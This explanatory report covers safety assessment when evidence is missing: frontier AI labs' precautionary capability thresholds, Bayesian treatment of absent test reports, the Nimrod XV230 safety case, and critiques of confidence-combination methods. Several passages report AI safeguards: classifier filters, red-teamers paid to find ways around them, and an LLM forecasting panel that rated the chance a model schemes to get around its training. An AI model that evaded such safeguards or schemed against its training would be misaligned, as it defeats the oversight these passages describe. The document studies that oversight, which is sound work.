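Companies that develop large AI models have to make similar decisions about misuse. They can't safely test whether a novice with a model's help could make a biological weapon, so they rely on substitute tasks and expert opinion. These leave a lot of doubt about what the model would enable in practice.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy requires them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires them if Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

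According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic therefore applied the protections as a precaution while it continued its evaluation. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

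The safeguards included separate AI models that checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of information, initially about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored past conversations, paid outsiders to find ways around the protections, and prepared to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. To make the model harder to steal, the company required two people to authorise access to its files and limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems.

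OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold for that level, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it classified its next major model, gpt-5-thinking.

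Anthropic treated its model as above the threshold because it lacked proof that the model was below it. OpenAI did the same, even though it lacked proof that its model was above the threshold. Anthropic's policy required this assumption, while OpenAI described it as a choice, and a requirement leaves a company less room to decide otherwise when a release is urgent.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity, even before testing it (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

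The rule was still in use in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it reported preliminary test results for the upcoming model Astra and said "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. About a week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

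OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model classified as High, and during development as well for one classified as Critical. A model that might be able to break into other systems by itself could cause accidents during training and testing, before any limits on customers apply.

These decisions resemble the US military's default for unfinished software work, because both assign a serious level before anyone has shown that the danger is real. But the military default mainly changes who must accept the risk, while the AI companies' assumption leads them to add safeguards. Those safeguards may not work, so the companies also need evidence that they do. This evidence is easier to gather, because testers can attack the safeguards without building a weapon. Anthropic reported that such tests had found a few potentially effective ways around its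 protections, and that it had identified fixes.

### Who bears the early risk

Early users of a new system may benefit from it, but other people often bear part of the risk. Airbags are an exception, since they mostly endanger the people they protect. SCSC notes that self-driving cars benefit their passengers, while pedestrians and cyclists may face a larger share of the danger, partly because sensors were worse than human drivers at detecting them.

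In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman similarly argued that developers expose the public to undue risk if they justify more testing mainly by the absence of accidents so far. He argued that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. Justifying testing this way is weakest at the start. With 80% prior confidence and no past operation, the worst-case chance of a mishap in the first month is about 20%, because the conservative calculation allows for a car that fails immediately.

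One reply is that the first stage should have protection that doesn't depend on the untested component, such as a trained driver or the factory's attendant and scanner. The method also limits the total risk. If each of three stages has a 10% chance of a mishap, 80% confidence that the car's accident rate is negligible keeps the total near 20%, compared with 27% if the stages were independent. That may be acceptable for a minor injury to a volunteer who understands the risk, but it is far too high for the death of a passer-by, so a regulator would have to demand much stronger prior evidence.

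Koopman proposes building up the safety case in stages instead of relying on accident-free testing. In the factory, this could mean that a good month is not enough reason to raise the vehicle's speed. The team would first have to support each claim about braking distance, detection range and steam at the higher speed, and check those claims against the month's records.

### Harms too rare to appear in a pilot

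A short pilot can't reveal most rare harms. In the example with one, three and then nine cars, the fleet drives about 130,000 kilometres in three months. Even if the cars had ten times the permitted accident rate, they would have about a 99% chance of completing that distance without an accident, so an accident-free pilot hardly distinguishes them from cars that meet the limit.

The calculation by Bishop and colleagues supports only a statement about the next period, and most of the confidence comes from the expert's prior belief. If a serious accident happens early on, the method no longer supports any confidence in future operation. They consider this reasonable because such an early accident would be very unlikely if the car met its target.

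Near misses can provide earlier warnings. If the factory's detector misses people 50 times for every injury, the team could learn about a problem long before anyone is hurt, as long as the scanner detects the misses and the log records them. This works less well for harms that aren't preceded by frequent near misses. A year without incidents doesn't show that an AI model is unable to help someone make a weapon, because perhaps nobody capable of using the help tried. Anthropic therefore sensibly requires a finding that the model is below the capability threshold, not just a period without incidents, before it removes its ASL-3 protections.

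### Limits that loosen

The limits may not last. By the end of a pilot, the company has bought equipment, promised deliveries and grown used to the system, and the people who set the original limits may have left. Each small extension can look harmless, even if nobody would have approved all of them at once. Anthropic and OpenAI also judge their own models against thresholds they wrote.

A staged release is meant to loosen a system's limits over time, provided new evidence justifies each step. A team can guard against loosening them too early by deciding in advance what evidence each extension requires and what would reverse it. SCSC's requirement to state how long a risk will last also helps, because a missed date is easy to notice.

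The confidence horizon could also set when an approval expires. If the factory's approval covers 1,000 encounters, the vehicle stops after the thousandth unless somebody has reviewed the record and approved the next stage. Bishop and colleagues show why that review should consider the fleet's growth rate. In one example, a fleet has grown steadily for five years without a mishap and has a horizon of 7.2 years. If the company then quadruples production, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes three more years without a mishap to recover.

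The review also has to cover software changes, since a clean record doesn't automatically carry over to a new version. If the factory retrains its detector halfway through a stage, it needs evidence that the new version is at least as safe, or it has to return to the earlier limits.

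## Does missing evidence point to danger, and can experts judge it?

Default risk levels, allowances for doubt, open objections and limited release all penalize developers for gaps in the evidence, but none of them requires anyone to show that systems with such gaps fail more often. If these systems do fail more often, an assessor who finds a gap should expect more accidents. Otherwise, treating the gap as risk is only a policy, and the assessor has to defend it on other grounds, such as its effect on developers.

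### When a missing report is a warning

A missing report is evidence of danger only if unsafe projects lack the report more often than safe ones do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are unsafe, and the report is missing from 60% of the unsafe projects and 20% of the safe ones. Then 60 unsafe projects and 180 safe ones lack it. An assessor who knows only that a project has no report should put the chance that it is unsafe at 60 in 240, or 25%, up from 10%.

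If the report were missing from 20% of both groups, 20 unsafe and 180 safe projects would lack it, so a project without it would still have a 10% chance of being unsafe. Missing evidence can even suggest safety. Factories write accident investigation reports after accidents, so a factory with none is probably safer than one with several.

Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence with a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. The ratio also applies to a missing report. In the example, a missing report is three times as likely if the project is unsafe, while a finished report is twice as likely if the project is safe. Finding the report therefore lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 5%.

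The ratio shrinks towards one when nearly every project has the same gap. If 95% of unsafe projects and 90% of safe ones lack a report, its absence raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 10.5%. Code analysis of neural networks is roughly such a case, because hardly any developer can complete it. An assessor therefore learns very little about a particular detector from the lack of a code analysis.

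### Not looking, and looking without finding anything

A safety case might mention no failures in steam because the detector passed its tests there or because nobody tested it there, and these reasons support very different conclusions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the factory's detector is blind in steam. A good test would expose 90% of blind detectors and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones. If the team runs the test and the detector passes, the chance that it is blind falls to about 1%. If the team skips the test because no staff are free at night, the chance stays at 10%, since the staff shortage is unrelated to whether the detector works in steam.

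A missing test would be more worrying if the team had started it, seen some misses and quietly stopped. If half of the teams with blind detectors did this, and 10% of the teams with sound detectors failed to finish for ordinary reasons, an unfinished test would raise the chance that the detector is blind to about 36%. The assessor should therefore ask why a test is missing before deciding what that means, and ask to see the logs of any tests the team abandoned.

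An assessor can also assume the worst without believing it. Since 1 encounter in 100 happens in steam or low light, a 10% chance that the detector misses everyone there adds 0.001 to the overall chance of failure, which is the factory's entire allowance. The assessor can refuse approval on that basis even if the missing test is no sign of danger, because the doubt already existed and the test could have resolved it.

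The ratio often matters less for release decisions than it seems. If the assessor thinks a missing steam test is between one and five times as likely for a blind detector as for a sound one, the chance of blindness is between 10% and 36%, and every value in that range is too high to justify release. The ratio matters more to a regulator who must choose which five of fifty suppliers to inspect.

A penalty for missing evidence can also change what gaps and finished reports indicate about safety. Once developers are penalized for a missing test, those who expect to pass will run it, and the remaining gaps will more often belong to those who expect to fail. But some developers will produce a document only to avoid the penalty, which makes a finished report weaker evidence of safety.

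### How much the missing result would have been worth

A missing test is a serious loss only if it could have distinguished good systems from bad ones. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities that software can update when one of them changes. The network models a program, its specification and its test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct.

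The specification is 99% likely to be correct. The program is 99% likely to be correct if the specification is, but only 50% likely to be correct if it isn't. A wrong specification also nearly always produces a wrong oracle, so the same mistake can cause a fault in the program and keep testers from detecting it.

In their results, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. They then require the team to show, before testing, that the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it is right. With this requirement, the figure falls to 13%, and a pass raises confidence in the program to 99.85% instead of 99.5%.

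Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the inputs, so these percentages are not estimates for a real system. The results also don't match the printed inputs. In their table, a faulty oracle passes 30% of incorrect programs, which would give about 14% and 8%. To get the reported 33% and 13%, a faulty oracle has to pass about 86% of incorrect programs. The testability requirement helps in both cases, but by less with the printed 30%.

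The network also contains a weak artifact that points to danger, a specification that is hard to test. In the paper's inputs, 80% of wrong specifications are hard to test, compared with only 5% of right ones. Under the paper's inputs, learning that a specification is hard to test raises the chance that the program is incorrect from 1.5% to about 8%, before anybody runs a test.

The factory's oracle is whoever decides whether a person was in the vehicle's path. If a reviewer decides this from the vehicle's own camera footage, steam will hide people from both the reviewer and the detector, and the detector will appear to pass. An assessor would lose very little if a report based on that review were missing. The loss would be much greater if the missing report relied on a list, written before each staged encounter, of where each person would stand.

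### Compliance and accident records

Assessors would ideally take these ratios from the records of past projects, but those records hardly exist. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe a 2014 workshop on whether software safety standards work. They found that little was known about this, and that nobody had measured how closely compliance correlates with safe operation. They add that definitive evidence is rarely available even for the individual techniques that standards require.

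Civil aviation has the best software safety record. DO-178B, its software guideline in 2011, set 66 objectives for the most critical level of software, 57 for the third level and 28 for the fourth. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, noted that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error. He concluded that the guideline seemed to work, but thought that the industry's experience, caution and safety culture might explain part of the record.

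That record has since become harder to interpret. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it false readings. The software did what its designers had specified. Graydon and Holloway had already warned that most software standards check whether a program meets its requirements, while safety may depend more on whether those requirements are right.

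Comparing failure rates across DO-178B's levels would reveal little about the effect of its objectives. Developers of less critical software complete fewer objectives, but the systems also differ in many other ways, as a cabin entertainment system does from a flight control computer.

The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is less favourable to standards. It found that software certification schemes have a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and others counterproductive. Critics of the Common Criteria, a security standard, complain that it has had little visible effect on the number of known vulnerabilities.

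This evidence consists of industry histories and expert opinion. None of it gives the rate at which systems missing a particular artifact went on to fail, and that rate is hard to measure. Critical software rarely fails, so *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* rules out judging standards by counting faults or failures. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) points out that results also depend on the engineers, managers and tools, and that companies interpret the same standard differently, so two projects that both claim to comply may have done quite different work.

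Graydon and Holloway also list several ways a standard might work, which affect what missing evidence means. Each required task may catch faults. If so, a team that skips a task leaves faults in the system, and doing the task later would remove them. Or the standard may mainly keep out developers who lack the skill to follow it. In that case, a missing document is a sign of a weak team, and writing it afterwards would fix nothing.

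Some people at the workshop believed that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, missing evidence is a weaker sign of danger when it comes from such a team than when it comes from a newcomer.

The assessor should find out why the factory's training record is incomplete. If the supplier lost one file in an office move and everything else is in order, the gap is probably harmless in itself. If the supplier also can't say which version of the software is in the vehicle, the missing record is one of several signs of carelessness, and the assessor should then check parts of the work that look complete.

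### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when nobody follows up gaps in the evidence. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot air duct in the lower fuselage, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling.

The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, examined it in his 2009 report. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

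At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that rating plainly wrong and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

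One accident can't establish that open hazards are more dangerous than closed ones. Because 40% of the hazards were open, the one behind the accident had a 40% chance of being open even if open hazards were no more dangerous than the rest. The review also didn't compare the Nimrod with aircraft that had similar gaps and never crashed. There may have been many, because Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally.

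The mechanism is more convincing than the percentages. To assess H73 properly, an engineer would have had to find out what was near the duct and when it was hot. Nobody did, and "Tolerable" replaced a blank entry that might at least have prompted someone to ask. A rule that kept unassessed hazards at a high default rating would have made it harder to enter "Tolerable" without an assessment, if someone had enforced it.

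Such a rule would not have caught the false entries in the Nimrod safety case. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK manual on safety cases for military aircraft, the Nimrod case relied on fire detection and suppression in the affected zone, which had neither. It described the duct as in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet was recording about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

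An assessor who counted missing artifacts would have scored these entries as complete. Maintenance crews could have corrected them in minutes. However, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. He had recommended that operators and maintainers take a major part in writing future ones, and that the ministry rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

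The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it included earlier fuel leaks and a ruptured hot air duct on another Nimrod in 2004. A team that already believes a system is safe will tend to treat missing evidence as a formality. Haddon-Cave also warned against trying to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during design decades earlier. He wanted teams with old equipment to look for its present hazards instead.

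### Twelve experts and one safety function

Without failure records, assessors have to rely on experts to judge how much a gap in the evidence matters. Bloomfield and colleagues ran an experiment on how 12 experts from several European countries judge a safety system. All were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had assessed them for many years.

The experts gave their judgements of one safety function's probability of failure on demand (pfd) four times:

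1. after a 20-minute presentation about the system, which came from a European nuclear research project;
2. after each expert had asked for more information and received whatever was available;
3. after everyone had seen all of the information that the others had received;
4. after a discussion in which they could compare their decisions.

Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or better, meaning a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.01. Yet their beliefs implied an average pfd of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1, because they thought the system could be much worse than their best guess but not much better.

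Most of that average probably comes from the 10% chance that the system does not meet SIL 2. If the experts expected an average pfd of 0.003 when the system met SIL 2, they must have expected about 0.073 when it did not, and those unlikely cases would account for nearly three-quarters of the overall average.

The split between the two groups is more troubling, since all 12 experts had access to the same information and had discussed it. The result also depends on the method used to combine their answers. Suppose nine experts say 0.01 and three say 0.1. The median is 0.01, the same as it would be without the three doubters, while the average is 0.0325. Neither figure shows whether the doubters had noticed something that the others missed, so an assessor should record their reasons separately.

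The experiment could not show which group was right, because nobody compared the answers with a known failure rate. It also covered only 12 people and one system, which is too few to establish how accurate safety experts are in general.

### Calibration and structured elicitation

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can learn this skill because they find out the next day whether it rained. A safety assessor who is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 10,000 may never find out whether the claim was true, and so gets little chance to improve.

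Structured elicitation tries to make up for this. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This limits the influence of the most forceful expert, though the group can still converge on a shared mistake. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another method, which scores experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know and gives more weight to those who do well. It depends on finding test questions that require the same skill as the real question, which is difficult for a new kind of learned component.

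*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a Delphi panel of language models. The researchers ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event in up to five rounds and, after the first round, saw a summary of the previous one. The researchers stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer gave more weight to copies whose estimates had stayed steady.

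The researchers first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended. The panel's answers were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, even though the humans had more recent information. The panel's answer was more likely to be wrong when the copies disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

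Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 30% of the questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human ones, which may have helped its calibration without making it better at predicting which events would happen. The researchers call their confidence in the method preliminary.

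The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case on cyberattacks. The panel gave probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of them, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that a model schemes to get around its training. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points.

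That consistency lets two reviewers run the same procedure and compare results. But 50 copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different training. Some of the flaws are also too vague to score. One is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", and there is no fixed date by which we will learn whether that was true. A panel's success on questions with clear answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions like this, and a better forecasting model would not solve the problem.

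The factory could learn more from its experts, human or otherwise, by asking narrower questions whose answers it can check. For example, it could ask how many people the detector will miss in the next 50 staged encounters in steam, then run those encounters in a night to find out. It couldn't check an answer to "How worried are you about the missing steam tests?" because that question has no right answer. After a few dozen checkable questions, the factory would know which experts to believe about gaps it can't test.

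### What data would settle the question

To find out whether missing artifacts point to danger, researchers need records of projects that turned out safe as well as those that failed. For each project, someone would have to list which artifacts were missing and why before release, while the outcome was still unknown. Accident inquiries can't supply these records because they start from failures, where investigators look hardest for gaps.

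A study of 200 projects could be large enough. Suppose 20 of them turned out to be unsafe, and a report was missing from 12 of those and from 36 of the 180 safe ones, the same proportions as in the earlier example. Missing reports would then be three times as common among unsafe projects as among safe ones, with a 95% confidence interval for that ratio from about 1.9 to 4.8. For a project with a 10% prior chance of being unsafe, a missing report would raise the chance to between 17% and 35%. If only 2 of the 200 projects were unsafe, the ratio would be too uncertain to be useful, so researchers would have to count near misses or failures in tests rather than accidents.

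Such a study would show whether systems with gaps in their evidence tend to be more dangerous, which is enough for a regulator choosing which suppliers to inspect. It could not establish whether filling a gap makes a system safer, because careful teams may produce both better documents and better systems. To test that, researchers would need an experiment that randomly assigns which teams skip a task.

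Learned components suit this kind of experiment better than aircraft software does. A laboratory could have 100 teams build a person detector for a simulated factory, with half of them randomly assigned to write a data specification first. It could then run every detector through millions of simulated encounters and compare the two groups' miss rates. Nobody would be in danger, and the failures would be frequent enough to count. The results might not carry over fully to experienced companies or to real steam, but they would measure an effect that people can now only guess at.

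Researchers could use the same detectors to test the experts. They would give assessors a safety case for each detector, with an artifact removed at random from some of the cases, and ask how likely the detector is to meet its target. They would then check these estimates against the detectors' results in the simulated encounters. If assessors lowered their estimates by 20 percentage points whenever a data specification was missing, but detectors built without one met the target just as often as the others, the assessors would be overestimating the risk from a missing specification.

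## Do confidence calculations register a missing piece of evidence?

When a missing test lowers an assessor's confidence in one claim, the assessor still has to decide how much it lowers confidence in the whole safety case. Researchers have proposed formulas for this. The assessor gives a number to each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument, and the formula combines the numbers step by step up to the claim that the system is safe.

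A serious gap at the bottom should cause a large drop at the top. In several published methods, it causes hardly any.

### Three ways to combine claims

In a Bayesian network, each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A claim with ten subclaims needs 1,024 entries, so assessors usually generate the table from a few settings. In Hobbs and Lloyd's method, assessors choose whether the claim needs all of its subclaims or only one, say how much each subclaim matters, and set an allowance for doubts that the subclaims don't cover.

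Methods based on Dempster-Shafer theory split each judgement into support, opposition and an uncommitted remainder, much as subjective logic does. Suppose a fault tree gives a claim 0.7 support, 0.1 opposition and 0.2 uncommitted, while test results give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The assessor multiplies each share of the first judgement by each share of the second. The products that pair support with opposition total 0.19, and the assessor discards them. The products that pair support with support, or support with an uncommitted share, total 0.66. The assessor divides this by the remaining 0.81 to get a combined support of 0.815, which is higher than either source gave alone.

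The third approach is a weighted average of the subclaims. Averages also appear in the other two approaches. For example, Ayoub and three co-authors use the Dempster-Shafer rule to combine two pieces of evidence about the same hazard, but average the results for different hazards.

### Graydon and Holloway's altered examples

In their NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. They rebuilt each method's published example where they could, then changed the evidence or the layout of the argument to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules as far as possible so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the method.

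They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this kind of test.

In six methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for others. Graydon and Holloway extended Ayoub's example to 21 hazards and supposed that the proof for one of them was worthless because someone had entered its premises incorrectly. Support for the claim that this hazard was under control fell from 0.80 to 0.05. But each hazard had only one twenty-first of the weight, so support for the claim that all the hazards were under control fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument would still have passed.

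Three methods gave different answers depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards. One of them, by Yamamoto, scores claims from −2 to 2. In Graydon and Holloway's example, nine hazards have perfect scores, and the only evidence about the tenth is an engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The system still scores 1.85 for safety, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". If the analyst combines the first nine hazards into one, the score drops to 1.25, although the system and the evidence are the same.

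Bloomfield and Rushby restate this objection with percentages. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the strong subclaim into ten, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9% while the weak one stays at 50%. A developer could therefore raise the average without collecting more evidence.

Graydon and Holloway also tested a Bayesian network that Xingyu Zhao and three co-authors published in 2012. The network estimates confidence that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated the known hazards. The published example had 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete and 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the first figure to 0.1%, the second fell only to 86.4%. Someone who is almost certain that the hazard list is incomplete has no good reason to be 86% confident in the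 system's safety.

A method by Nair and colleagues can miss a gap because it checks whether a record exists. Its checklist for a hazard log includes whether an independent person verified the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who work independently, attend the right workshops and have well-documented histories of failure. The method could give their hazard log the highest rating.

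### Why an average can exceed its weakest claim

The averages of 72.5% and 90.9% are both too high under probability theory. If a system is safe only when two hazards are both under control, nobody can consistently be more confident in its safety than in the control of either hazard. With 95% confidence in one and 50% in the other, confidence in the system's safety can be at most 50%.

A weighted average worked for the factory's failure rate because each encounter happens in exactly one situation. But the claim that the detector works in every situation is true only if all of the subclaims are true. An assessor who averages their confidence in the subclaims is estimating the chance that the next encounter goes well, not the chance that the detector works everywhere.

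### Why products and sums of doubts sink

An assessor can instead multiply the subclaims' confidences, which is correct if every subclaim has to be true and the doubts are independent. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the assessor can add them up and subtract the total from one, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the inputs.

In both calculations, a weak claim lowers the result however strong the other claims are, but both give very low results for large arguments. If a safety case needs all of its 110 pieces of evidence and the assessor has 99% confidence in each, multiplying the confidences gives 33%. The doubts add up to 110%, so the second method gives no confidence. To reach 95% overall by either method, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in every piece.

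If an argument multiplies together its confidence in 110 pieces of evidence, each at 99%, its overall confidence is 33%. If confidence in one piece falls to 50%, overall confidence drops to 17%. But an argument with 178 pieces at 99%, and no serious gap, also comes out at 17%, so overall confidence is a poor guide to whether evidence is missing.

Graydon and Holloway found that a method by Cyra and Górski, which multiplies beliefs about hazards, can give the same result for many small doubts as for one large gap in the evidence. They applied it to a system with 20 hazards, rating the control of four as certain, 13 as very high confidence and three as high confidence. The result was very low confidence in safety. They got the same result when 19 hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no evidence about the twentieth. A manager who saw only the result couldn't tell which case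 applied.

These totals are also too pessimistic for most real systems, because they assume that one false claim makes the whole argument fail. For example, a test report may overstate its coverage without making the vehicle dangerous.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina's *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (2021) tries to correct a flaw in the Bayesian networks. A network normally includes the chance that a conclusion is true even though one of its premises is false. Assessors can rarely estimate that chance, and if they set it too high, confidence can stay high after a crucial premise fails. Nešić and colleagues leave it out and calculate only a lower limit on confidence, which counts nothing for cases where a premise is false. They report sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. But the lower limit still depends on all the premises being true together, so it will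 usually fall as an argument grows.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended products and sums of doubts. In December 2025 they stopped recommending these for general use and proposed a new method in response to Graydon and Holloway. Reviewers still calculate confidence only after Assurance 2.0's checks for soundness and open objections, but they now choose the rule for each step based on how its subclaims are related.

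The table applies their rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | Add the doubts and subtract from one | 55% |
| All must be true, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third, given that the earlier ones are true | 76.1% |
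| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | Weighted average, here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently supports the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from one | 99.7% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in a side condition, a claim about what must be true for the step to work. In the hazard example, the side condition is that the list of hazards is complete. With 90% confidence that the developers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby give 0.009% for the pessimistic case because they misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%. With the correct figure, their method gives 0.09%, which is still sensible.

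They also say that the argument should have been rejected before anyone calculated confidence in it. Reviewers could not accept a side condition with so little support as true, so the argument would fail the check for soundness. An argument with one weak subclaim among 20 would fail for the same reason. They admit that most of their own formulas are also insensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and they rely on the earlier review to catch it.

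They dismiss the example of splitting a strong subclaim into ten as contrived. They argue that if a developer divided a test campaign into ten parts, each part would justify less confidence than the whole, so the average would not jump.

### How much of the critique survives

The side condition resolves the objection about the hazard list, since confidence in safety can no longer exceed confidence that the list is complete. But it can also lower confidence too much. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. The assessor is 90% confident in the side condition that the two methods are different enough, so the final figure is 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the analysis did not weaken the tests.

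Their answer about splitting works for a divided test campaign, but not for ten separate hazards that each have full evidence. Weights work better. If the strong subclaim has half the weight, splitting it into ten parts with a twentieth each leaves the average at 72.5%. Someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine the result.

In the factory example, overall confidence depends heavily on how the conditions are weighted. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in the detector in both daylight situations and none in steam and low light. Weighting by encounters gives the untested conditions 1% of the weight, and overall confidence is 94%. Weighting by estimated risk, with untested conditions counted as certain failure, gives them 98%, and overall confidence is about 2%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a weight should reflect a subclaim's share of the concerns or risks,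 which favours weighting by risk, but a team could easily weight by encounters instead.

The choice of rule matters just as much. In the table, the same three inputs leave a doubt of 45% under the harshest rule and 0.3% under the most generous. Even the method's inventors average their confidence in claims that must all be true. In their testing example, they average confidence in the specification, the test results and the test oracle to get 96% confidence in the program. By that rule, confidence would still be 65% if the oracle were certainly wrong. They acknowledge that these claims depend on one another and recommend a purpose-built Bayesian network for such cases.

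The soundness check only partly answers the objection about hidden gaps. It would catch the factory's missing steam tests, but the confidence figure would not help. An average can still hide a claim that is weak but good enough for reviewers to accept. If they accept 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 60%, the average is about 93%, less than two percentage points lower than if all 20 were at 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby give no confidence level below which reviewers must reject a claim. They also rework the example about taking a dangerous AI function out of service, in which two of the three subclaims had confidence levels of only 48% and 56%. If reviewers can accept such claims as true, the soundness check is much weaker than the reply suggests.

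Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning numerical confidence to individual claims can expose weak ones that a yes-or-no review would accept. An assessor can get this benefit without combining the numbers, by reviewing the claims in order of confidence, starting with the lowest.

### Carrying uncertainty through the whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a whole argument, giving every claim and piece of evidence its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For each link, the assessor also states what to believe about the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false. This lets the assessor express doubt about the reasoning itself, as a side condition does.

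Their example has seven claims and three pieces of evidence. They set belief in each conclusion at 0.95 if its premise was true and at zero if the premise was false. When they made all three pieces of evidence completely uncertain, the top claim was also completely uncertain, with no belief and no disbelief. With perfect evidence, the top claim had a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and all of that uncertainty came from the links between premises and conclusions.

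But one of the seven claims had no evidence at all, even in the case with perfect evidence. It was one of two claims meant to show independently that a hazard was under control. The rule for combining independent sources ignores a source that provides no evidence, so the unsupported claim did not reduce confidence that the hazard was under control. That is reasonable if the claim was optional. But if the developers promised two independent lines of support, a reader can't tell from the total that they delivered only one.

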